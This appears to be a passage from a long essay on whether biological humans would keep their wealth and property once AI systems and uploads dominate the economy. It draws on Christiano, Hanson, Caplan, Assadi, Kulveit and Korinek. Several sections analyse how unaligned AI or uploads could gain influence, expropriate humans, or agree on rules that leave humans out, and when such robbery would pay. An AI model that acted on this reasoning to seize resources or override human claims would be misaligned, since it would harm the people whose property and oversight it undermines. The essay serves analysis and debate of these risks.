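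Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave this idea a general form. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as Hex can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

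Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Using an argument from Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at acquiring influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so the AI gets 1% and the humans keep 99%.

A freed robot with a $1 billion fund might discover that it can earn 30% a year by founding chip-design companies. If ninety-nine human funds of the same size employ AI agents that are just as clever and entirely loyal, they will found such companies too. Competition may lower the return to 15%, but it will do so for everyone. In the formula above, humans then collect 99% of founders' gains, so p equals h and the human share stays the same without anyone having to index.

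Christiano offered this as an assumption for other arguments and did not claim to have shown that it is true. It fails if the agents aren't loyal, or if loyal agents are slower or more expensive than disloyal ones. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano added that it could also fail if people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano at length, thought that loyalty itself could be a handicap. An agent that defers to its owner also defers to the owner's mistakes, and some strategies may be too subtle for a person to understand and therefore to approve. Christiano answered that the owner need not approve each step. He had in mind an instruction like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than "start a car company". That seems reasonable for investment, since many people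 already leave the details to a fund manager. But the owner would have to trust the agent's account of what "in control" means, and would have trouble checking it without being able to follow the strategy. Dai also pointed out that Christiano's earlier proposals were about agents with much narrower instructions, which are easier to supervise but less able to compete.

Humans may also want different things from their money than AIs do. Christiano conceded that an AI that cared more about the distant future than humans do might gain a one-time advantage in shaping it, but he thought this wouldn't change the basic contest. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be very large. Copying an AI's strategy can't remove this difference in aims, because impatient humans could save as much as the AI but prefer not to.

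Taylor's symmetry also depends on a fixed total, so that one side's loss is always another's gain. The total is not fixed if a side can threaten to wreck the economy. Suppose that either side can start a fight that it would win 60% of the time and that would otherwise wreck the economy for everyone. Humans value victory at 10, a peaceful defeat in which they stay rich at 7, and a wrecked economy at 0. Starting the fight is worth 6 to them on average and conceding is worth 7, so they concede. A rival that values victory at 10 and everything else at 0 would rather fight. The rival gets its way because it has less to lose, even though the two sides are equally strong and have the same options.

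The assumption is also about groups of similar size. Ninety-nine human funds of $1 billion each could hire the same advisers as the robot. Several million people with $30,000 each have more money in total than the robot, but none of them can do what it does unless somebody pools their money.

### How long fortunes have lasted

If wealth naturally stayed where it was, human investors would have less to worry about. Genealogies and censuses make it possible to check.

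Clark and Cummins, in *How Long do Wealth Shocks Persist?*, used a database of more than 430,000 people in English families with 494 rare surnames. A man's wealth at death still had a correlation of 0.32 with the wealth of his ancestor at the start of a six-generation chain. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) On average, the first man in the chain was born in 1769 and the last in 1925. Inherited money may explain this link across a century and a half, but rich families may also pass on habits, abilities and connections, and the correlation doesn't show which of these kept the descendants rich.

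Clark and Cummins used the number of children in a family to study inheritance, because it changed how much money each child inherited without changing what kind of family they came from. They find no sign that English couples limited births within marriage before 1880. The spouses' ages and the husband's social status explain only 7% of the variation in family size, so the rest was close to random. Edward Cazalet, who died in 1883 with about £346,000, had one son, who left £652,000 when he died. Richard Pulteney, who died in 1874 with £500,000, had twelve surviving children, who left about £27,000 each.

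Among the children of fathers with above-average wealth, having twice as many siblings who reached adulthood reduced a child's wealth at death by about 22%. Among grandchildren the reduction was about 10%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Among great-grandchildren the difference had disappeared, although the margin of error allows a loss of up to about 12%. Yet a great-grandfather with twice the wealth still had great-grandchildren who were about 29% richer. Clark and Cummins conclude that the inherited money stopped mattering within three generations, but that descendants kept the behaviour and ability to accumulate wealth.

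If they are right, the result is a bad sign for humans who plan to live on their investments while others do the thinking, because heirs without the skills that had built the money lost it, even under stable law and with no superhuman competitors. But part of the convergence came from poorer heirs catching up. Children with three or more siblings typically died with more than they had inherited, so they were accumulating wealth of their own, which most people do partly by working. In an economy where human labour earns little, poorer heirs could no longer catch up this way, and a lucky inheritance might matter for much longer.

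The very top of the American distribution has been even less stable. In *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, Kalsi and Ward (2025) linked census records from 1850 to 1940 to follow about 85 million people over ten-year periods and trace nearly 15 million grandchildren back to their grandparents. Within ten years, 72% of the richest 1% had dropped out of that group, as had 85% of the richest 0.1%. Of those with a grandfather in the top 1%, 93% were not in it themselves.

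The censuses did not record total wealth, so Kalsi and Ward had to use substitutes such as the value of real estate. A clerk's slip or a wrongly matched name could make a rich man appear to lose everything, and they accept that they may have overstated the turnover. As a check, they looked at which households had two or more live-in servants, a sign of wealth that a census taker was less likely to get wrong. Of the households that had them in one census, 71% didn't in the next. Turnover was also high in better modern data from Norway, where only about 17% of the top 1% were still there decades later.

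Wealthy grandparents still helped a great deal. The 7% of grandchildren who stayed in the top 1% is seven times what chance would produce, and for those with a grandfather in the top 0.1% the figure was 13.5%. A family that left the top 1% could also have dropped only to the 97th percentile and remained very comfortable, but the figures don't show how many did.

Neither study can be applied directly to biological humans as a group, because rates of decline for single families exaggerate how fast a species would lose its wealth. When a Vanderbilt drops out of the top 1%, another human moves in, so the human share of wealth doesn't change. When Pulteney's estate goes to twelve children, each gets less, but the family as a whole loses nothing. Bad luck also averages out across eight billion people, who won't all put everything into canals just before the railways arrive, as one family might.

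A weakness that everyone in a group shares doesn't average out. Nearly all landowners held land and knew little about industry, which makes their class a better guide than a single family to how humans might fare. If humans in general are slow to understand what machine-run firms are doing, or can't invest in them early, diversifying among humans won't help. A landed family that fell behind could marry an industrialist or send a son into business. Humans would have few comparable ways to catch up if digital minds founded nearly all the new firms. Uploading might be one, but the wealth of people who upload would no longer count as belonging to biological humans.

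### Dividing the human share among humans

A human share of 10% could mean that everyone is comfortable, or that a few thousand families own a tenth of everything and all other humans own nothing. If total wealth grows 1,000-fold while the human share falls from almost 100% to 10%, human wealth grows about 100-fold. Someone who began with $50,000 and kept pace with the average would then have about $5 million, while someone who began with no wealth would still have none.

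About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. The richest 1% of households held 54% of publicly traded stock in 2023, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half held 1%. Real estate, typically a home, makes up about half the wealth of these poorer households. A cheap house is nearly the worst asset to own in an automated boom, because it plays no part in making robots, chips or energy, and the ultra-rich won't want it.

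Even partial automation can widen the gap. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how technology affects the distribution of wealth as well as wages, and finds that automation increases inequality by raising the returns to wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would make inequality compound. As long as production needs workers, adding machines makes workers relatively scarcer and raises their wages, which limits how far the owners can pull ahead. That limit disappears once robots can staff the factories.

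The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a high level, such as 0.95. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich instead saved a larger share of their income or earned higher returns, income inequality would keep rising towards 1.

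Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn more partly because the fastest-growing firms stay private for much of their growth. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel connect this rise to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as an unproven technology. A large investor can pay experts to examine the technology in confidence, but a small investor can't, and publishing the details would give it away. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares, and the firm has less reason to list them. If wealth became concentrated enough, few firms might find a public listing worth paying for "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

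Small investors still have some indirect access to private investments. Listed companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and banks lend out the savings of millions of people. AI might also make unproven technology easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could help by making it easier to list a firm or by letting some banks invest deposits more freely, but they doubt that the gap in returns would close completely. Landowners face the same difficulties with indexing, but here the difficulties leave some humans with lower returns than others.

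Appetite for risk would also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investment multiplies the stake each year by either 2.5 or 0.3, with equal chances. Its average return is 40%, but someone who puts everything into it has 75% of their money left after one good year and one bad one (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75). Someone who invests 38% each year and keeps the rest in cash is 15% ahead after the same two years. The Kelly rule is to invest the fraction with the highest long-run growth, here about 38%. Trammell and Patel note that if people save at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. The same applies between humans and digital minds, so a cautious human who keeps 90% in cash falls behind a digital mind that invests closer to the Kelly fraction, however patient the human is.

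They advise anyone who cares about relative position to start accumulating early. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what would happen if everybody took such advice. In his model, AI takes over all human labour on an uncertain date, and each household receives AI labour in proportion to its wealth at that moment. Each dollar saved therefore earns the ordinary return and also buys a larger claim on everyone's former wages. Because all households save more for this reason, none gets ahead of the others, and they all give up consumption for no gain. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before any AI arrives, compared with about 3% without this extra saving.

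Maresca assumes the rule for distributing AI labour rather than deriving it. He also fixes the total amount, so one household's gain is another's loss, whereas a real economy could build more. His model includes no digital minds that own wealth. If it did, the race to save would look less wasteful to humans, because saving that cancels out among them would still raise their combined share relative to digital minds.

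### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks that Trammell and Patel have described an outcome that requires very specific conditions. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income reaches zero only in two cases. In the first, machines are perfect substitutes for people, so humans have no comparative advantage in any task. In the second, human work keeps some value, but capital grows without limit until wages are negligible beside it.

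Unlimited growth requires the return on one more machine to stay above a minimum forever, however many machines already exist. That minimum is the return savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, plus the share of its value the machine loses each year. Rapid progress makes last year's AI hardware obsolete, and Albrecht thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible, which would put the minimum at 33%. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops. Capital's share of income might by then be 70% or 80%, but not 100%.

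That matters a great deal to people without property. If all capital were distributed like American stock, with 1% in the hands of the poorer half, and wages were equal, the poorer half would get 15.7% of all income when capital's share was 70%, with 0.7% coming from capital and 15% from wages. When capital's share reached 100%, they would get 1%. Over the last stretch of Albrecht's curve, someone who owns an index fund would notice little difference, but someone who doesn't would lose nearly all their income.

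The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht has missed the point by asking how easily capital could replace labour, because the essay is about a world in which it already has. That is a fair reading of the essay, but Albrecht is asking how the world would get there, which could take a long time. Albrecht's perfect-substitutes case is also less unusual than it sounds. In Hanson's growth model, people can always find work at the price of the machine that would do it instead, so they keep their comparative advantage but may still earn too little to feed themselves.

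Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a global, progressive tax on capital that they admit would slow growth. He argues that workers would pay for it. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 20% tax means that machines must earn 5% before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment. A tax in every country at once would stop capital from moving abroad, but it wouldn't stop people from saving less. His argument is strongest during the transition. Once there are no wages left to cut, the tax slows growth instead, as Trammell and Patel say.

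Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He grants that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, but says some of those premises are never stated. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible decisions in a world of minds that outmatch theirs, and everyone must respect human property indefinitely. If AIs can own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, since the best returns would go to whoever lets an AI do the investing. That reason isn't enough, because an AI can invest on a human's behalf, as Christiano assumes. But Mowshowitz is right that the essay considers charitable trusts as a growing class of owner and doesn't consider AIs.

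He also doubts that inequality among humans would be the thing to worry about. If he had a thousand times his present wealth and nobody he loved had to die, he wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies, though he accepts that great wealth tends to turn into power. He does worry about people with no capital. Hanson warns that humans without assets, insurance or charity could starve, and Mowshowitz similarly concludes that once such people's labour is worth nothing, they will die unless others support them through taxes or gifts.

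Supporting people who owned nothing would be cheap. If total human income were forty times today's and half of humanity owned nothing, paying each of those people today's average income would take 1.25% of the total. But the people who depended on the payments would have no work to withhold and no property to sell, so they would have little to bargain with if the owners decided to stop paying.

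## Whether human property would be respected

People who live on payments from others have little bargaining power, and owners may have hardly more once they do no work and command no force. A deed or share certificate has value only while judges, police officers and whoever runs the business honor it. For biological humans to end up rich, digital minds would have to keep honoring human property claims long after they could safely stop.

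### Fear, friendship and retirement

In 1994 Hanson asked what would happen if uploads took over by force, refusing to repay their loans and seizing other property. He compared this to today's children one day refusing to repay their student loans or pay for Social Security, and to short people rising up tonight to kill all the tall ones. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if they organized, he argued, but such revolts are rare. Short people would hold back because some of their best friends are tall, and because blond people might be the next victims, followed by any other group.

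Fear of being robbed next is a weaker deterrent than it seems. If five groups each own 20% of all wealth, and four of them rob the fifth and split its share equally, those four own 25% each. If three of the four then rob the other, and each is equally likely to be the victim, each has a 75% chance of owning a third of all wealth and a 25% chance of owning nothing. That averages 25%, still more than the original 20%. The prospect of a second robbery therefore deters the first only if the groups dread losing everything, or if owners who fear robbery stop investing and everyone gets poorer.

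Uploads might well dread ruin. Hanson expected selection to make them casual about the death of a single copy, but he thought it would also favour roughly logarithmic values for short-term gains and losses. An owner with such values may risk part of a fortune but never all of it. A lineage that accepted a 25% chance of ruin whenever a gamble offered a profit would not last long.

Hanson's argument also relied on personal ties. He noted that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, as when neighbouring nations go to war or slaves rebel. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. He thought a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Assadi, in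 *The case for AI property rights*, adds that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, so keeping AIs as slaves could lead them to treat all humans as the enemy.

Hanson's 2016 forecast makes this advice look hard to follow. He expected uploads to crowd into a few dense, hot cities that ordinary humans would find inhospitable, while humans controlled most of the rest of the Earth. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would also experience a human friend's ten-second pause before replying as a wait of nearly three hours. In 1994 Hanson had associated this kind of separation with violence.

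By 2016 Hanson preferred to compare humans with retirees, whom societies rarely kill for their property. Workers leave retirees alone partly because they love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and partly because retirees can vote. Uploads would also expect to grow old in a way, since Hanson thought their minds would become inflexible after perhaps a century or two of work, when they could retire to a slower speed. At a thousand times human speed, a 150-year career would take about eight weeks of calendar time. Retired uploads would live closer to a human pace, and a war among faster uploads could ruin them as easily as it could ruin humans. Hanson expected them to be humans' allies in keeping upload society stable.

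Both groups would want peace, but fast uploads could still protect their own retirees and rob everyone else. To a fast upload, a retired upload is a former colleague and perhaps a copy of the same person, while a biological human would be more like another country's pensioner. On the podcast AXRP, Assadi relied little on the retiree analogy because people have special norms about the old. Uploads would at least start out with those norms, whereas an artificial agent might never acquire them.

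### A thousand generations in one

Caplan's main objection is that uploads would experience millennia in one human year, so even a small risk per generation would add up quickly. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he argued that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That figure requires about 100 upload generations a year. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year, and the risk would be 18% in the first year and 45% over three years.

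The general rule is:

chance of escaping conflict = (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the risk in each upload generation and n is the number of generations. If uploads run a thousand times faster than humans, about 1,000 of their generations fit into one of ours. With a risk of only 0.1% per generation, the chance of getting through all of them without a conflict is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

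Caplan himself did not expect this to happen. In a summary for Econlib, he wrote that if AIs are psychologically like robots, humans will stay in charge and nobody will expropriate them. He thought people would choose robot-like minds to emulate. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he also thought humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. He objected to Hanson's version, in which uploads keep ordinary human personalities, including the capacity for hatred.

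Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. He could say little about what might happen after the age of uploads, which he expected to last a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that this missed the point, which was whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. They may have disagreed less than the exchange suggests. After a debate that autumn, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson put the chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%.

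Caplan's calculation is correct if every generation faces the same risk, independently of what happened before. Other assumptions give very different answers, even if the first generation's risk is still 0.1%.

| Risk per upload generation | Chance of escaping conflict for 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% |
| Either zero or 0.2% throughout, with equal odds | 57% |
| Zero throughout with 90% odds, 1% throughout with 10% odds | 90% |
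| Starts at 0.1% and falls by a hundredth of itself each generation | 90% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every 500 generations | 11% |

The second and third rows describe uncertainty about whether upload society is stable. Surviving the early generations would be evidence that it is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% because they think there is a 10% chance that the society is dangerous should therefore worry much less about the thousandth generation than someone who thinks every generation faces the same small risk.

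The last two rows depend on whether the danger to human property fades or grows over time. Caplan expected it to grow, because within a few generations uploads would have a separate identity and social network, with few human friends left. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that it could also grow if each AI had, say, a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, because once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the whole system.

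Speed may also matter less than Caplan's formula implies. Uploads can argue, form factions and develop grievances a thousand times faster than humans, but robots, factories and weapons operate at physical speeds. If the time needed to build an army limits a revolt, the risk depends more on calendar years than on generations.

As the human share of wealth shrank, robbers would also have less to gain by taking it, so human property would be safer from robbers who want only wealth. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and robbing them would frighten other owners so much that a fraction c of all wealth disappears. The robbers begin with 1 − h of the original total and end with 1 − c, so as a group they gain only if h is greater than c. If c is 10%, robbing humans who own 90% of everything multiplies the robbers' wealth by nine, but robbing humans who own less than 10% leaves the robbers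 poorer. The most dangerous period would therefore come early, when humans own nearly everything and have just stopped contributing anything, although they might still control the army then.

### Rules that leave humans out

Assadi argues, in effect, that c is very large. He notes that Alaska's non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. On this view, property is a coordination device in which owners respect one another's titles because each expects the others to, even if they don't care about one another.

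His evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so these figures don't measure the effect of expropriation alone. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running the farms and factories, whereas biological humans in an automated economy wouldn't be running anything.

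Filan argued that if humans own assets but produce nothing, machines could agree to rob only those who do no useful work. A machine with a job would have no reason to feel threatened and would keep working, which makes c small. Assadi replied that useful machines will themselves become obsolete. An agent that expects better models to replace it will want to keep its savings afterwards, so it should oppose any rule that lets others rob those who do no useful work.

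Filan wondered whether agents might keep upgrading themselves and never become obsolete. Assadi replied that even a group of AIs with a secure position might need weaker AIs as workers, who could strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans being robbed. But a strong AI that seized the weaker ones' computers could run copies of itself on them, which makes robbing them more tempting than invading a territory such as Alaska. Assadi answered that the victims could destroy their own hardware first, so there would be nothing to steal.

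Fear of obsolescence is the better of these replies, but it protects humans only if machines see them as the first group to become useless. Machines could instead adopt a rule that nobody may rob a digital mind, which would protect obsolete robots but not biological humans. That rule would also be easy to apply, because telling a brain from a computer takes less judgement than deciding whose work is useful.

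Assadi considers this rule, property for AIs only, and argues that most ways of dividing the world never lead to war. He expects AIs to differ greatly in their skills and to enter the economy gradually, working in organizations that also include humans, so coalitions would more naturally be mixed. He compares the relationship to that between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's legal structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart, because both grew up under the same law.

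The ice-cream seller also has customers who vote and a government that Amazon doesn't control. Groups without such protection have fared worse, though Assadi notes that even conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He considers British colonists' destruction of Tasmanian society the clearest exception, and attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system.

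The Cherokee case is more troubling for his argument, because the Cherokee had adopted American farming methods and a government modelled on the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration then expelled them. Assadi considers this irrational because it taught other tribes that American promises were worthless, but even if he is right, the Cherokee still lost their land. He describes Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, a partly coerced sale of most of the land in return for farm tools and training, as economically rational though not necessarily just. If a similar deal left humans with a tenth of their property, they would lose nearly all their wealth even without total expropriation.

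Assadi still puts the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery at roughly 5% to 10% even if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. His argument is strongest where many different agents distrust one another and none can act alone, and weaker if they can meet in a legislature and agree on a new rule.

### Losing property without a theft

A legislature can transfer most of a group's wealth with a tax that treats every owner alike. Imagine one trillion uploads and eight billion humans, with humans holding 90% of all wealth. Each year the government collects 2% of everyone's wealth and divides the proceeds equally among all minds. If everyone invests what they receive, and all wealth earns the same return, then after t years:

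human share = n + (h₀ − n) × e^(−τ × t)

Here h₀ is the initial human share of wealth, τ is the tax rate and n is the human share of the population, about 0.8%. The human share of wealth falls from 90% to 50% in about 30 years and to 13% in a century, and eventually settles at 0.8%, equal to the human share of the population. If returns are 20%, human wealth still grows at about 18% a year, so humans become rich but marginalized even if they are as thrifty and skilled as uploads. If uploads spend the payments instead of investing them, both groups' wealth grows more slowly and the shares hardly change.

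Whether humans could stop such a law depends on why governments listen to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments listen partly because people vote and partly because the state has needed them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. Even dictators need most people to go along with them. If machines do the work, fund the budget and fight the wars, governments lose these reasons to look after their citizens, even if elections continue.

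There is some historical support for this. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026) argues that states funded by broad taxation have tended to spread power widely, while rulers who lived on war booty, royal estates or slave labour could ignore their subjects. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* similarly argues that robot soldiers may carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore. It also suggests that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. That would give humans some leverage, but using it would be dangerous. Assadi said he was "not at all optimistic" about humans who waged a terrorist campaign against AIs.

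Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but gradually lose influence over the economy, much as in Hanson's forecast. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The first can lead to the second because losses in one area make people less able to protect themselves in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings more favourable laws and more profit. In the tax example, humans with a smaller share of wealth would have less to spend on lobbying against the next increase.

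As long as humans own the machines, a tax on machine profits is a tax on humans, so the state still depends on its citizens for revenue. But the owners have little power to withhold it. Workers can stop a factory by refusing to work, but shareholders in an automated factory can't, because production doesn't depend on their work. If the machines obey the government, it can collect the tax without the shareholders' consent.

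However, rights can survive after the state stops needing particular people. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Pensioners and severely disabled people have property rights in many countries although they neither work nor fight. These examples don't show what happens when the state needs nobody, because Norway still depends on its workers and most pensioners have working relatives.

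Later critics have questioned other parts of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose influence. But people who saw their incomes and influence shrinking would have reason to interrupt that progress, and at first they would have the votes to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, praises the paper for showing how competition contributes to two other dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power. That leaves open how much danger would remain without those two. If every voter had a loyal AI adviser that could explain what a tax bill would do to their savings over 30 years, a slow loss should be easier to prevent than a sudden one.

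Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyal AI would be enough, since anyone who refuses to let machines make decisions may lose out to rivals who allow it. An AI adviser can warn its owner about a bad law, but the warning helps only if the owner can still act on it. Humans therefore have a better chance against gradual loss than against a revolt, if they act while governments still need them.

### Humans as the tax collectors

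While humans still write the laws, they can use the same powers against digital minds. Hanson expected strong pressure to do so, because voters who already object to competition from foreign workers would be unlikely to welcome "machine-people" with strange values, and might demand a ban on uploading or copying.

Hanson argued for taxing uploads rather than banning them, because a ban would destroy the gains that could compensate the losers. With a tax, total wealth would grow more slowly than with untaxed uploads but faster than with no uploads, and the government could pay people who lost their wages. He admitted that someone would have to identify those people, and that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone.

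In the contract lawyer example, a tax on copies would fall first on lenders and later on clients. Each copy earns $5,000 a year, of which $3,000 covers running costs and $2,000 goes to the lender. If the government charges $1,000 a year for each copy, lenders at first receive only $1,000, a 10% return on a $10,000 machine, and stop financing new copies. Once demand for lawyers has grown enough, the wage settles at $6,000 and lenders earn 20% again. If clients would hire 2,500 copies at $5,000 but only 2,000 at $6,000, the tax raises $2 million a year and 500 fewer copies exist.

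This complicates Hanson's remark that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. Copies at the floor already earn the least they will accept, so in the long run their clients pay the tax. If those clients are biological humans, much of the money moves from some humans to others. A legal limit of 2,000 copies would produce the same $6,000 wage, but the $2 million would go to existing uploads.

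Neither measure does much for the human share of wealth, because copies that start in debt own almost nothing. Protecting that share would require a tax on what digital minds have saved. If machine-owned wealth would otherwise grow faster than human wealth by d a year, and humans tax it at a rate τ and invest all the proceeds, then:

long-run human share = τ ÷ d

This holds as long as τ is less than d. With the five-point gap used earlier, a 1% annual tax stops the human share from falling below 20%, and a 2.5% tax holds it at 50%. The share settles because tax revenue rises relative to human wealth as machine-owned wealth grows. A modest tax would therefore prevent marginalization if humans could collect it forever and didn't spend the revenue.

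Both conditions would be hard to meet. Digital minds would have to keep paying a tax to support a small minority who do no work, even after gaining the power to repeal it. Heavy or unpredictable taxes could also provoke the conflict Hanson feared, and Salib and Goldstein's proposed bargain depends on AIs expecting to keep what they earn. A reader discussing *Beyond Control*, an essay on AI rights, asked whether humans would be tempted to pass a law confiscating AI wealth once there was enough of it. Another replied that the gains from continued trade would eventually make confiscation self-defeating. That might deter humans from taking everything, but not necessarily from imposing a 1% tax, which would leave most of the trade intact.

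Competition between countries would limit both taxes and bans. Uploads can travel over ordinary communication lines, so an upload with $1 million could avoid a $10,000 annual tax by sending itself and its investments to a country that doesn't charge one. A government could more reliably tax data centres and other property within its borders than the minds that own them, but investors could then build new data centres elsewhere.

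A ban on uploads faces the same difficulty. Hanson thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads, and that even a world government might miss copies hidden by cryptography. If countries with 90% of world output banned uploads and grew at 4.3% a year, while the rest allowed them and grew at the 45% in Hanson's model, the smaller group would match the larger group's output within seven years. Humans in the countries with bans would still own everything at home, but their share of the world's wealth would shrink, and their governments would be losing the means to defend it.

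Hanson also argued that a ban could make the eventual transition worse, because computers would keep improving while it lasted. The first uploads could then run faster and make cheaper copies from the start. They would have a larger advantage over later uploads, and everyone else would have less time to adapt. A ban could still be worthwhile if people used the time to spread ownership or agree on a common tax, but Hanson feared that sudden change would raise the risk of war.

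## Whether scarce land and energy could price humans out

Biological humans could keep all their property and still go hungry if the price of food rose faster than their incomes. Factories can make some goods in any number, but the supply of other useful things, such as land, can't grow in the same way. If a woman's income buys a thousand times as many robots as before but only half as much farmland, she is richer only if she can live on what the robots make.

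Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, observes that people and machines use different goods. Human goods take more human labour to produce, so the price of machine goods should fall faster, and the economy should seem to grow faster when measured in machine goods. He told the Darden School of Business that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. He listed the rising price of land in Silicon Valley as one sign of this, though people who want to live near good jobs also bid up that land.

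A biological human needs food, somewhere to live, some energy, and air cool enough to survive in. Machines can compete for nearly everything needed to produce food. Solar farms can take up wheat fields, data centres can draw on rivers used for irrigation, and computers can use energy that tractors and fertilizer plants need. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that a large and growing number of other goods may also stay in limited supply. Shortages of some of these goods, such as sea views, would not threaten anyone's survival.

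### The return of Malthus

For most of history, land was the bottleneck and people were disposable, according to Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI*. The Industrial Revolution reversed this, and AI may reverse it again by turning labour into something that factories can produce. His 2018 model describes what could follow:

output = T^α × (Aʰ × Lʰ + Aᵐ × Lᵐ)^(1 − α)

As in his general framework, T is the fixed resource, L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α is the fraction of output that goes to the owners of the fixed resource. Humans and machines both multiply when they have more than they need to maintain themselves, and dwindle when they have less.

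Take an island where α is one half. A person and a machine each need one unit of output a year, and a machine does the work of four people. Without machines, the island supports 1,000 people.

| | People | Machines | Output | Land rent | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Humans own the land | 1,333 | 667 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Machines own the land | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.125 |

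When humans own the land, the island can support a third more people than it could without machines. Their wages cover only a quarter of their needs, and rent covers the rest. The machines earn just enough to keep running, so the figures are the same whether humans own them or they are free. Korinek describes the free version as "emancipated but broke". When machines own the land, they spend the rent on more machines. A person who arrived looking for work would earn an eighth of what they needed, even though output would be four times its level before machines.

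Human landowners could also keep their numbers down and live well. Suppose 1,000 people own the island and each machine does the work of 100 people. A person's wage falls to a hundredth of a unit, which would starve a tenant, but because land is scarce, each owner also collects 25 units of rent. Korinek (2021) likewise expects the gains from automation to go to the owners of land and energy in the long run.

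He finds that as machines keep improving, human wages and numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines receive only their upkeep, which in effect means they have no property rights. The second is that human goods require no fixed resource that machines value. The third is that machines depend on some good that only human labour can provide, which is hard to count on for the reasons given earlier about yoga teachers and therapists.

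Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion about wages in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), but expects it to take longer. He argues that new technology could raise labour productivity faster than scarcity lowers it, perhaps for many years. Once invention approaches its physical limits, more machines on the same land can only push wages down. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. That would depend on how fast those incomes grow compared with the price of food.

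### When rent outgrows income

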